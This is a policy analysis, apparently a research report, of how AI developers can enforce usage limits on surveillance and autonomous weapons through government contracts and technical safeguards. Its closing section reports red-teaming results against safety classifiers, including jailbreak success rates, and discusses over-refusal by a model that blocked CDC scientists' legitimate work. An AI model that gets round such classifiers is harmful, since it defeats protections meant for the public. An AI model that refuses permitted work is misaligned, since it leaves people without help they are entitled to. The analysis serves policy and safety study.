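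With the rival at 110, the customer loses only 30 by punishing a supplier, but it also gains less from each supplier that gives way, because it can already get an unrestricted model worth nearly as much. At 10 per supplier, it would have to sway more than three to gain more than it loses. It may have a stronger motive for penalising a supplier it no longer needs, which is to deter the rival from adopting the same limit. If the rival did so and its product became worth 80 to the customer, the customer would lose 30 on every purchase from it.

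The developer also has a reputation to protect. If the penalty is certain, refusing leaves the developer 150 worse off than conceding (−200 versus −50), so refusal makes sense only if avoiding the precedent is worth more than 150. Each later customer who would have accepted the limit, but now insists on its removal because someone else got it removed, leaves the developer with −50 instead of 100, a loss of 150. The developer should therefore refuse if it expects a concession to spoil more than one later deal. Both sides have the same threshold of one deal only because of the numbers in this example.

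If the penalty were −500 instead of −200, the developer would need to expect more than three spoiled deals to justify holding its limit. A government that can restrict a supplier's business with other agencies and contractors can raise the penalty greatly without changing the value of the developer's precedent. Reputation therefore protects a developer best against ordinary customers, who can do little damage compared with the value of its other business.

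Kreps and Wilson's result also relies on the assumption that a tough store never gives in, so a single surrender permanently proves that a store is weak. Real customers may be more forgiving. If a developer drops a limit for a reason unrelated to a customer's threats, later customers could infer that threats would not have worked, but only if the developer lets them see the reason.

### Unwritten cases and the fear of hold-up

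The discussion so far has assumed a perfectly clear limit and a contract that covers everything. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), starts from the opposite assumption. In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but nobody thought to mention it in the contract. The mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and it can demand a high price to switch. The plant can't easily buy elsewhere because it sits next to this mine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

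The plant's owner can foresee the danger, so he may build the plant halfway between several mines instead and pay more for transport for as long as it runs. The loss from hold-up thus includes investments that people never make because they fear it.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use the term "residual right of control" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which belongs to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of books and then wants more. The contract doesn't provide for a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides. They built on the work of Oliver Williamson, who had emphasised the opportunism that follows when a firm makes an investment that is worth less outside the relationship. Williamson (2018) describes governance as the means of creating order that reduces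 conflict and lets both sides gain.

Either party to an AI contract can become vulnerable to hold-up, where the other party exploits its dependence. A customer that builds a model into its planning systems and trains its staff on it becomes dependent on the developer. Emil Michael's worry about the Pentagon's reliance on Claude was at least partly a worry about hold-up. A developer that pays for security clearances and a special version of its model becomes dependent on the customer, which can demand better terms at renewal.

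A second reason for a developer to bind itself, which customers should welcome, is to limit its own control over how they use the model. Under case-by-case approval, the developer decides every use the contract doesn't mention. It can promise to use that power sparingly, but Grossman and Hart explain why such a promise is weak. An owner can't commit to intervening only selectively, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody managed to specify in advance. A short, closed list of forbidden uses works better because the developer keeps a veto over those uses and gives up control over everything else.

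Schelling also argues that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because nobody would lend them money or sign contracts with them if their promises couldn't be enforced. In the same way, a developer makes itself a safer supplier by giving the customer an enforceable right to every use outside its list of prohibited uses.

"Any lawful use" clauses instead give the customer all the residual control, within the law. Hart describes a more drastic cure, in which the plant buys the mine. A government that compels a developer to supply a model without limits gets similar control without paying for the company, though it might get less than it hoped for. Hart notes that buying the mine would be worth little if the mine's manager were indispensable, since she could demand a huge raise for following orders. An existing model is like the mine, but the researchers who would have to build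 its successor are more like the manager, and an order to supply the model does not guarantee their cooperation.

### Limits that a developer cannot lift

The strongest commitment is one that its maker has no power to undo. Schelling gives several everyday examples. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock system. Banks put time locks on their vaults. At Yale, where he taught, instructors couldn't change a course grade once the university had recorded it. Threatening the driver, the bank's staff or the instructor is pointless because they can't do what is demanded.

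In the numerical example, incapacity removes the second row of the table. An unrestricted sale is not available at any price, so the customer chooses among 80, 70 and 40, and takes the limited model. Even a customer that can bind itself gains nothing by doing so in that deal.

To bind itself, a developer has to be unable to concede, which is easy to confuse with being unable to enforce a limit. Anthropic's two limits were hard to enforce because it lacked access to Claude Gov, but it could still have dropped them at any time by signing a new agreement. Removing a limit built in through training takes more time and work than a signature does, but the developer still has the staff and equipment to train a different version, and the customer can demand one.

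A developer can also let someone else decide. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised him to pay up to $16,000 and cannot legally meet again for several months, so his limit is firm until then. A developer could give a separate body the sole power to change its red lines and have that body meet only on fixed dates. Customers would then approach the body itself, as the house seller approached the third person in the bet, so its members need to be hard to lobby and have no stake in the sale.

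The customer has to know in advance that the developer cannot give in, or it will make its threat anyway and then feel obliged to carry it out. Being unable to give in also doesn't protect the developer from a customer that is punishing one supplier to warn the others, or from one that can buy a better product elsewhere.

### How exact a line has to be

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because it defines a breach in advance, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it required. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Standards adapt to the facts, but they are less certain and require trust in whoever applies them. A red line is meant to be a rule, whereas case-by-case approval is a standard that the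 developer itself applies.

Schelling wants limits to be exact because people can avoid enforcing vague ones. Once a breach has happened, the punishment would hurt both sides, so both would like to conclude that the line wasn't quite crossed. He gives an example from 1950, when the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not yet set the base amounts, and setting them would involve judgement. Nobody could have told afterwards whether it had adjusted anything, so the plan was not believable.

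His remedy is to penalize something visible, even if it is not what matters. The law may have to punish carrying a weapon when the real concern is its use. A developer following this approach would forbid specific, checkable acts, such as running a model over bulk location records of a country's residents, instead of banning mass surveillance in general. The narrower wording would miss other kinds of surveillance, and a determined customer could look for them.

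Schelling also thought that commitments need a principle behind them. A union can't convincingly commit itself to a wage of $2.07½ an hour, because $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, but it can commit itself to the principle of cost-of-living increases that produces that figure. A developer therefore has to state a principle that explains why it won't move, and define it in checkable terms so that others can see whether it has moved.

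A customer can also get around an exact line in small steps. If the developer's only remedy is to end the contract, each minor overstep will seem too small to justify it. Schelling suggests dividing the punishment too, with a small penalty for each step. An early, low-stakes demonstration of firmness is more believable than a single drastic punishment held in reserve.

### The case for flexibility

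Fixed limits do harm when they are badly drawn. Suppose a limit blocks a use that the developer would have been happy to sell, worth 100 to the developer and 120 to the customer. Enforcing the limit takes 40 from the customer and benefits no one. Michael's missile question was meant to show that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons had this flaw. A developer can fix such a mistake by reinterpreting the limit. But Schelling thought that a party that wants to concede should look for just such an excuse, one that also persuades the other side. A reinterpretation offered under threat therefore looks much the same whether it corrects an error or hides a concession.

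Facts also change after the drafting, as the ash in the coal did. A developer can allow for this by revising its red lines only outside negotiations. Schelling observes that American negotiators have a firm position when Congress has fixed their limits by law and won't reconvene before the talks end. Congress can still change the law later. Similarly, a developer that reviewed its red lines once a year and refused to amend them between reviews could still learn from new facts, but no single customer could force a change during a negotiation. However, a mistaken line may stay in place for months.

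That delay is hardest to defend in an emergency. Suppose the unrestricted model is now worth 1,000 to the customer instead of 120, and nothing else in the table changes. Threatening a penalty is then worthwhile if the customer sees more than about a 4% chance that the developer will yield, compared with 50% before. A red line that was firm enough for ordinary business will deter hardly anyone from making the threat. The developer may not want to deter it either, if lives depend on the answer and its own payoff has changed from −50 to a gain.

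Allowing the customer to get approval by telephone in an emergency lets each side exploit the other. The developer has the most bargaining power when a delay would do the customer the most harm, and the customer has a reason to call every urgent request an emergency. An exception agreed in advance and tied to visible conditions, such as an incoming missile, avoids both problems for emergencies that someone foresaw. In an unforeseen emergency, either the customer breaks the contract and answers for it later, or the limit holds and people bear the consequences. No contract wording can remove that choice, which is the best argument for keeping a developer's list of red lines short.

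Commitment is also dangerous when both sides can commit. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and so lose a sale that would have suited them both. In the numerical example, if the developer has sworn never to concede and the customer has sworn to punish refusal, the developer ends up with −200 and the customer with 40, when they could have had 100 and 80. Anthropic and the Pentagon were close to this position in February 2026, when Anthropic had refused publicly and the Pentagon had issued a written order covering all its AI contracts.

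Kreps and Wilson analysed a version in which each side is unsure whether the other is tough, and both behave as in a game of chicken. In each round, a side that is only pretending to be tough will probably hold out once more, because giving in would leave it worse off for the rest of the game. Both sides can therefore lose money for a long time. If neither is pretending, the fight lasts until the end.

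The arithmetic depends on each side knowing roughly what the other stands to gain and lose, which real negotiators may not know. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) criticises Schelling on similar grounds, arguing that his reliance on microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook led him to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, the cases he used to justify his approach. An official who cares most about not being defied by a contractor would rank the rows of the table differently, and a developer that had based its commitment on the customer's commercial interests would misjudge him.

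Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, carrying it out no longer serves its purpose, and both sides would be better off calling it off. They disagree about how, because each way of backing down makes one of them look weaker in the next negotiation. A settlement usually needs new wording that lets each side say it kept its word, or a wider agenda that makes it hard to measure who conceded what. A developer that wants to leave room for such a settlement has to state exactly which use its red line forbids and leave the rest of the deal open.

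## How does a contract hold a limit, and where does its wording fail?

A contract turns a developer's limit into a promise by the customer. For the promise to hold, its wording must cover the use the developer wants to prevent, and the developer must be able to learn of a breach and respond to it.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. How much they can restrict depends on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate.

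The 2026 dispute involved three kinds of clause. A categorical ban forbids a use even where the law allows it. A law-based ban forbids a use only as far as a statute or government policy already restricts it. An "any lawful use" clause contains no ban of its own.

| Clause | Published words | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's categorical ban | No "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", in the District Court's summary | The full government version of the policy |
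| OpenAI's law-based ban, February 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require "human control" | The rest of the contract, including its dispute terms |
| OpenAI's amendment, March 2026 | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Any definition of "domestic surveillance" |
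| Any lawful use | "for all lawful uses", in the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic | Most of the contracts that suppliers signed |

Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* noted that neither company had released its full contract, and the copies Biddle described are heavily redacted. Summaries of Anthropic's ban also differ. Amodei's public statement referred to "fully autonomous weapons", while the court papers refer to "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, describes an addendum for government users that prohibited using Claude "in connection with" either activity. That phrase could extend the ban to supporting work, such as writing software for a weapon that runs on another model.

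OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds restrictions, most of which refer to existing law or policy. These restrictions are narrower than the red lines that OpenAI announced alongside them. The company's public red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract rules this out only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

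### Location records on 20 million Americans

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys phone location records on 20 million Americans from a data broker. The records identify each phone by a number instead of a name. The agency has a model find the address where each phone is kept at night, match it against other purchased files and attach a name. The agency can now look up where any of those people has been.

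The purchase is probably legal. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that US law currently lets the government buy commercially available data. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, concluded that agencies may also analyse such data with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the supplier object only if it can point to a law that forbids the project.

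Anthropic's ban seems to cover this case, since most people would call a record of the movements of 20 million named Americans mass surveillance. But the agency could argue that it watched nobody and only analysed a product any company could buy. It could also argue that it was looking for foreign agents, and Anthropic's policy for government customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. Either argument might succeed because the ban doesn't define "mass surveillance".

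Anthropic seems to have seen the problem. According to the Internet Governance Project, it asked for explicit language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal in any case. But if officials use "mass surveillance" to mean only the kind that the law forbids, that assurance doesn't cover lawful purchases of location data.

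OpenAI's February text would have done little to stop the project. It bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but an agency with a written purpose and some internal rules can say that its monitoring is constrained, and can also dispute whether information on sale to anyone is private. The text also requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several statutes and Pentagon directives, but this does not prevent a purchase that complies with all of them.

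In the amendment of 2 March, the Pentagon accepted that the limit prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". An agency that builds the 20 million histories in the example in order to watch those people would breach it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, attributes the amendment to public backlash, including an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott. The Pentagon thus gave OpenAI something close to what it had reportedly just refused Anthropic, though with qualifications about intent and existing law.

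The qualification about existing law is the opening phrase "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman finds it unclear whether the phrase limits the ban or merely reinforces it, though she thinks the rest of the agreement suggests that the government keeps the power to interpret it. If the phrase limits the ban to illegal surveillance, the ban again fails to cover the location project. A good argument against that reading is that buying commercial data is generally legal, so the sentence about purchased data would prohibit almost nothing, and courts prefer readings that give every part of a contract some effect.

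### What counts as intentional

The amendment bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Suppose the agency wants to find the associates of a few hundred foreign agents, and it identifies all 20 million phone owners because it can't tell in advance which ones are associates. It could say that it intended to track the foreign agents and that everyone else's data was incidental.

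EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the government has used this defence for years, describing its collection of Americans' communications under foreign surveillance programmes as incidental. Tech Policy Press raised the same concern about large datasets. Tillipman warns that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or controls incidental results, the word "intentionally" may make the prohibition ineffective.

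The Pentagon still has a reasonable case for some test of intent. An analyst searching a foreign dataset may come across an American by accident, and a ban without such a test would put the department in breach each time. But a test that depends on the agency's purpose is a mistake. A ban on *knowingly* processing Americans' records in bulk would allow the analyst's search and still apply to the agency, which knew the file contained those records when it bought it.

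Tillipman suggests another solution, putting controls on the incidental results themselves. For example, the system could hide every American's name until an official gives a written reason for seeing it. The agency's intentions would then matter less, because the contract would regulate a step that leaves a record.

The term "U.S. persons" also limits who is protected. In American surveillance law it covers citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, but not students or workers in the country on temporary visas. OpenAI's amendment adds "nationals", which doesn't cover those visa holders either. Anthropic's ban uses "Americans", a plainer word that is harder to apply.

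### Law at signing or law as amended

When a contract refers to a law, it can mean the law on the day of signing or the law as later amended. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen its limits. In Washington Technology, Tillipman found only limited support for this in the published text. The reference to the Pentagon's weapons directive is dated 25 January 2023, but the years attached to the surveillance statutes are only part of their names, and Congress has amended those statutes many times. A contract meant to fix them at a given date would normally include words such as "as in effect on" that date, and OpenAI has not published any such wording.

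A clause that ties the contract to the law on the day of signing protects a developer only if the law later becomes looser. If Congress made the law stricter, the Pentagon would have to obey the new version anyway. Such a clause does nothing to limit the location project, because the law at signing already allowed the purchase.

Freezing the version of a rule that a contract cites matters most when the customer writes the rule. The Pentagon can revise its weapons directive without asking Congress, so if the contract followed whatever version was current, the Pentagon could relax a limit on its own conduct by rewriting the directive.

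Even a frozen text can be reinterpreted. The Pentagon and OpenAI may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but Tillipman notes that they will agree only until the government changes its reading.

### One operator and 40 drones

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop. If an operator has selected the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous.

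The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. It also requires rigorous testing and, for many autonomous systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

Suppose one operator supervises 40 armed drones. A model selects the targets, and the operator can cancel any attack. If the drones launch 40 attacks in two minutes, the operator has an average of three seconds to consider each.

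Under the directive, these drones are autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon may use them if they pass testing and review. An "any lawful use" clause is even looser, because the directive is department policy and breaking it is not necessarily illegal. Under that clause, only the law, including the law of war, would limit the drones' use.

OpenAI's contract turns part of the policy into a promise by requiring verification, validation and testing before the Pentagon deploys AI in such systems. Its ban is much weaker. The model may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where the rules require "human control". The Pentagon can reply that the model does not act independently while an operator is watching, and that the directive requires appropriate human *judgment* rather than control of each attack. Read literally, the ban may not apply to the 40 drones. OpenAI relies mainly on its cloud-only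 deployment to keep its models out of such weapons. The March amendment did not change this part of the contract, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed in Fortune (2026).

Whether Anthropic's limit covers the drones depends on which wording counts. "Fully autonomous weapons" suggests that no person is involved, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban doesn't apply to drones whose operator has a cancel button. "Lethal autonomous warfare" omits "fully", and the directive's own definition would help Anthropic argue that a supervised drone is still autonomous.

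The Internet Governance Project criticises the term "fully autonomous weapons" as imprecise, arguing that no existing weapon decides to kill without any human involvement and that the US military speaks of autonomous systems instead. The criticism of "fully" is fair, because the directive does not define a "fully" autonomous weapon. But it does define autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target, a test a contract could use.

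The wording also matters for Michael's question about hypersonic missiles. Intercepting a missile kills nobody on board, so a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare arguably never covered it, though a ban on fully autonomous *weapons* might. Some of the argument over missile defence may therefore have come from using two names for one limit.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by describing the conduct it wants to limit. The clause might require a named operator to approve each target before an attack on people, with an exemption for intercepting missiles and drones. This wording forbids the 40-drone arrangement, whatever anyone calls it. It also forbids arrangements that some officers would defend, such as an attack on a large formation when there is no time to approve each target. With precise wording, the two sides have to settle that disagreement before they sign the contract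 rather than after.

A clause that relies on someone else's policy also takes on that policy's exceptions, which the developer did not negotiate. If a developer adopts the directive as its limit, for example, it accepts that the directive exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

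### Who interprets the limit and who can lift it

Someone has to decide whether a proposed use falls within a clause. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's approach would let a private contractor decide which lawful uses were off limits. OpenAI's limits, as Tillipman describes them, refer to legal authorities that the government itself interprets. This has practical advantages, because the Pentagon's lawyers already know the surveillance statutes and can draw on decades of court decisions, whereas nobody has established what "mass" means in a software contract.

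The difference between an explicit ban and a purely law-based clause matters less in daily use. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so officials would have been the first to interpret its ban. The two approaches differ only in a dispute, when Anthropic could argue that a lawful use had broken the contract, while a developer with a purely law-based clause has to persuade a court that the government misread the law.

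A contract could give the decision to someone else, such as a panel of security-cleared lawyers that both sides appoint. The panel could rule on a planned surveillance project within days, but that would be too slow for an incoming missile.

The same difference in speed explains the trouble with exceptions such as the real-time call to Anthropic that Michael described in his account of the 4 December 2025 meeting. Anthropic maintains in its D.C. Circuit brief that it never said it wanted to approve the department's operational decisions.

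If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was badly designed. Whoever answered the phone would have needed a security clearance and enough information to judge an operation within minutes, and would then have shared responsibility for the result. But the call would have provided only legal permission. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so an officer who could not wait could have used the model and dealt with the breach of contract later. The operational risk was that a conscientious officer would delay to respect the contract.

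Surveillance projects and weapons need different procedures. The location project would take months to buy and build, so the agency would have time to ask for a written exception. OpenAI's contract already works this way for the intelligence agencies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman said that serving agencies like the National Security Agency would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The customer has to ask before the work starts, and no supplier has a role during an operation.

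The parties to a weapons contract have to agree on exceptions in advance. They could also let a senior commander set a limit aside in an emergency and report the decision to the developer within a fixed time. This would keep the developer out of the operation, but the commander would be judging their own decision, and the developer might never receive enough detail to disagree.

### Passing the limit down the chain

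How the government buys a model determines whose terms the negotiation starts from. Tillipman describes several routes. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, negotiation starts from the supplier's standard terms, and the agency can obtain broader rights only if the supplier agrees. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration's central schedule inherits the master agreement's terms and has little power to change them. An AI feature added to an existing software subscription usually comes under that subscription's terms.

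The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transactions", which cover research, prototypes and some production and fall outside the main federal procurement rules. These agreements have no standard terms, so a developer has only the limits it negotiated.

The limit then has to apply to the person using the model. Suppose the analyst in the location project uses Claude inside a platform built by a prime contractor. The developer's contract is with the contractor, which promised to respect the ban on mass surveillance. If the contractor's agreement with the agency allows any lawful use and has no flow-down clause passing on the ban, the analyst has broken no promise. The contractor has broken its promise to the developer, perhaps without knowing it. To enforce the limit, the developer would have to act against a business partner for something the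 partner's customer did.

Adding a flow-down clause later is hard because the platform company would need the agency's consent. If the agency insists on the right to any lawful use, the company has to choose between its customer and its supplier. Tillipman notes that the developer's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses a model it gets through an integrator.

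The government can pass its terms down the chain much more easily than a developer, which can only ask each partner to agree. The government's "all lawful uses" clause would have covered contractors and subcontractors, and after the designation the Pentagon ordered officials to write the ban on Anthropic's products "into all current and future contracts".

A limit on using a model may also fail to cover the model's outputs. Once the model has linked names to the records, the agency can export the file and share it with another agency. OpenAI's published clauses restrict the use of "the AI System", but anyone who receives the file can search it without using the system. A developer that wants to restrict use of the file would need a clause that covers outputs.

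### What the developer can do about a breach

A developer can't respond to a breach that it doesn't know about. The contract can require the customer to report breaches, but the officials who decided that a use was permitted would also decide whether there was anything to report. If the use is classified, an employee who disagreed with them could not simply tell the developer. Asking third parties about a use is also risky, as Anthropic found when it questioned a vendor about one military operation.

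An audit would give the developer its own evidence. To audit the location project, the developer would need cleared staff and records of what the analysts asked and which files they used. The agency would have to open records of intelligence work to a supplier. OpenAI expects its cleared engineers and researchers to be "in the loop", but the contract language it published includes no right to inspect records. Tillipman adds that the government itself struggles to get audit rights when it buys AI on commercial terms.

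Suspending service could stop a breach while the two sides argue, but under ordinary federal contracts a contractor typically has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation afterwards. That process can take months or years and usually ends in a payment. The law that sets it up does not apply to other transaction agreements, under which the developer can suspend service only if it negotiated that right. OpenAI has not disclosed what type of contract it signed or its terms on notice, disputes and the time allowed to correct a breach.

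Termination is the remedy OpenAI mentions publicly. It ends every use of the model, good and bad, and it comes after the breach. A developer will hesitate to withdraw a system over one disputed database when soldiers depend on it. The government may also refuse to stop using it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

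The government has far more ways to end or change the relationship than the developer does. Anthropic's brief lists many of them, including terminating a contract whenever this is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, ordering a supplier to stop work, and negotiating with the prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. Anthropic cited these powers to argue that the Pentagon did not need to blacklist it, but they also show why a developer's threat to leave gives it so little leverage.

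Damages compensate the party that suffered the loss. In the location example, that is the people in the database, who have no contract with anyone involved. The developer's own loss might be harm to its reputation, which is hard to price. The parties could agree on a fixed sum per breach, but American courts will not enforce it if it amounts to a penalty. In a classified case, the government may also be able to keep evidence out of court by claiming it contains state secrets.

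Putting existing law into the contract helps a little, because it gives the developer a legal argument it would not otherwise have. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the same conduct broke its own agreement. The developer still has to discover the breach.

A limit with such weak remedies can still affect behaviour, because agency lawyers read contracts before approving projects and many officials will avoid a use that the contract plainly forbids. The Pentagon also treated such limits as important, since it risked losing a model it depended on in order to remove two restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce. Its officials may have been defending a principle or worrying about later suppliers.

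### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021. Its terms, as journalists have reported them, go further than the Pentagon's clause by restricting how the suppliers may respond to misuse.

Google has repeatedly stated that its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quoted an Israeli government overview according to which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. Israel's finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential. A related document on third-party software in the project's online marketplace rules out restrictions of any kind, "including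 'permitted use' rules". Asked about the documents, Google replied that it had been clear about the terms and that nothing had changed.

Google knew about the imbalance before it won the contract. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that the terms would be non-negotiable and that the Israeli government could change the contract unilaterally. He added that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over breaches of the rules on permitted uses.

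A later investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian drew on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. It reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies, and that they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is an "any lawful use" clause in which the customer's own law decides what is lawful.

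The contract also reportedly gives the customer a right to notice. If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone, the company must signal this with a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount corresponds to the country's dialling code, so an American order would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels. Google said any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations was false, Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality orders, and the ministry called the claim that it compels companies to break the law baseless.

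The reporting relies partly on leaked documents and unnamed sources, and the companies have not confirmed which demands they accepted. EFF pressed both companies to address the human rights risks and reported more than a year and a half later that neither had taken meaningful action. A contract with the reported terms would leave them little room to act even if they wanted to.

Microsoft, which had separate contracts with Israel, cut off the Israeli military's access to some products in September 2025, after the same journalists revealed that the military had stored a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could do this because its contracts did not forbid the cutoff and reporters had supplied the evidence. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the collection to Amazon.

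## What can technical safeguards hold when someone else runs the model?

Microsoft was able to cut off the Israeli unit because the recordings were stored on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic could not do the same with Claude Gov, which ran on systems that the Pentagon and its contractors controlled. Developers have seven main technical safeguards, and what each one lets them see, block or withdraw depends on who runs the model. The table shows what each one usually allows, though a particular agreement can allow more or less.

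| Safeguard | Developer-hosted | Cloud-hosted | Closed network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Block requests; developer sees them | Block requests; developer sees them if the host shares records | Block requests; developer sees nothing | Block requests until a user retrains the model |
| Classifiers | Developer flags, blocks and adjusts | Same, if the developer runs them | Customer holds the scores and the settings | Users can leave them out |
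| Usage monitoring | Prompts and patterns across accounts | Whatever the host shares | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Nothing |
| Control of the servers | Developer can stop any use | Host can stop any use | Customer controls the servers | Each user controls their own |
| Cleared staff on site | Seldom needed | See what the customer lets them see | See what the customer lets them see | No customer to send them to |
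| New versions | Developer replaces the model when it likes | Developer offers; host or customer may keep the old one | Developer offers; customer tests and decides | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Through the host | Future versions only | Impossible |

### Trained refusals and the CDC

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. The refusal is then part of the model's parameters, so it stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a closed network where the developer can run nothing else. But when a model on a closed network declines a request, only the customer sees the refusal.

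The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of this protection, and Anthropic's two limits on it were "purely contractual". Training may make a model decline an obvious request to spy on Americans, but the developer can't be sure the model will recognise less obvious ones.

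Refusals also hinder customers with good reasons for asking, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025. The commercial model it was using has to suit the whole public and can't check who is asking, which probably explains the CDC's trouble. A detailed question about a dangerous pathogen is routine from an epidemiologist but may be a warning sign from a stranger.

An employee who needs an answer sees a refusal as a failed task, and she can't tell whether the model misread her question, applied a rule or changed since last week. After several refusals, her agency will reasonably call the tool unreliable, whatever the developer's reasons for the rule. Anthropic told the Pentagon during their talks that the CDC issue was "now almost resolved", so the repair was still unfinished while Michael was asking whether the military could depend on Claude in a missile attack.

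Anthropic could adapt the model for the CDC because it knew who the customer was and had no objection to the work. It can't make a similar change for a use that crosses a red line, because it refuses that use to every customer. A customer who wants the forbidden use will therefore keep seeing the refusal as a defect.

The Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of both the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, told its staff to stop using Claude. An FDA employee then told the news site NOTUS that "there is no substitute" for it in serious scientific work. This is one anonymous opinion from a different agency, but it suggests that a model can be very useful and still refuse often enough to worry a customer who needs an answer every time.

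### How often classifiers get it wrong

The best published results for classifiers concern weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When they tested Claude with 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

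The protection raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts against an earlier version, no human tester found one method that worked across most of the forbidden questions, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that refused only 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing its baseline did. Both papers come largely from Anthropic, which sells the model these systems protect.

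These numbers don't apply to Anthropic's two red lines. A classifier can detect a request for a nerve agent recipe from the text because the request is dangerous whoever sends it, but a request that is part of a surveillance project may look like office work.

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when banned requests are rare. Suppose the users of a government system send a million requests a month, of which 200 belong to a banned project. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will produce 190 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. If it only raises alerts, someone with a security clearance has to read nearly 700 requests a month. If it blocks the requests it flags, about 500 legitimate ones fail every month. If the project's requests look so ordinary that the classifier catches only 20% of them, it will produce 40 correct alerts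 and still about 500 false ones. These numbers are invented, but a government customer with mostly lawful work faces the same problem.

The threshold at which a classifier blocks is therefore worth arguing about, because whoever controls it has much of the power. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage".

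Developers are sometimes right to adjust a filter on request, and the CDC needed something similar. But if the customer can have any setting changed, the filter is only a default. A developer that wants a classifier to enforce a red line has to keep control of the settings for that line, even if it negotiates all the others.

### Requests without their purpose

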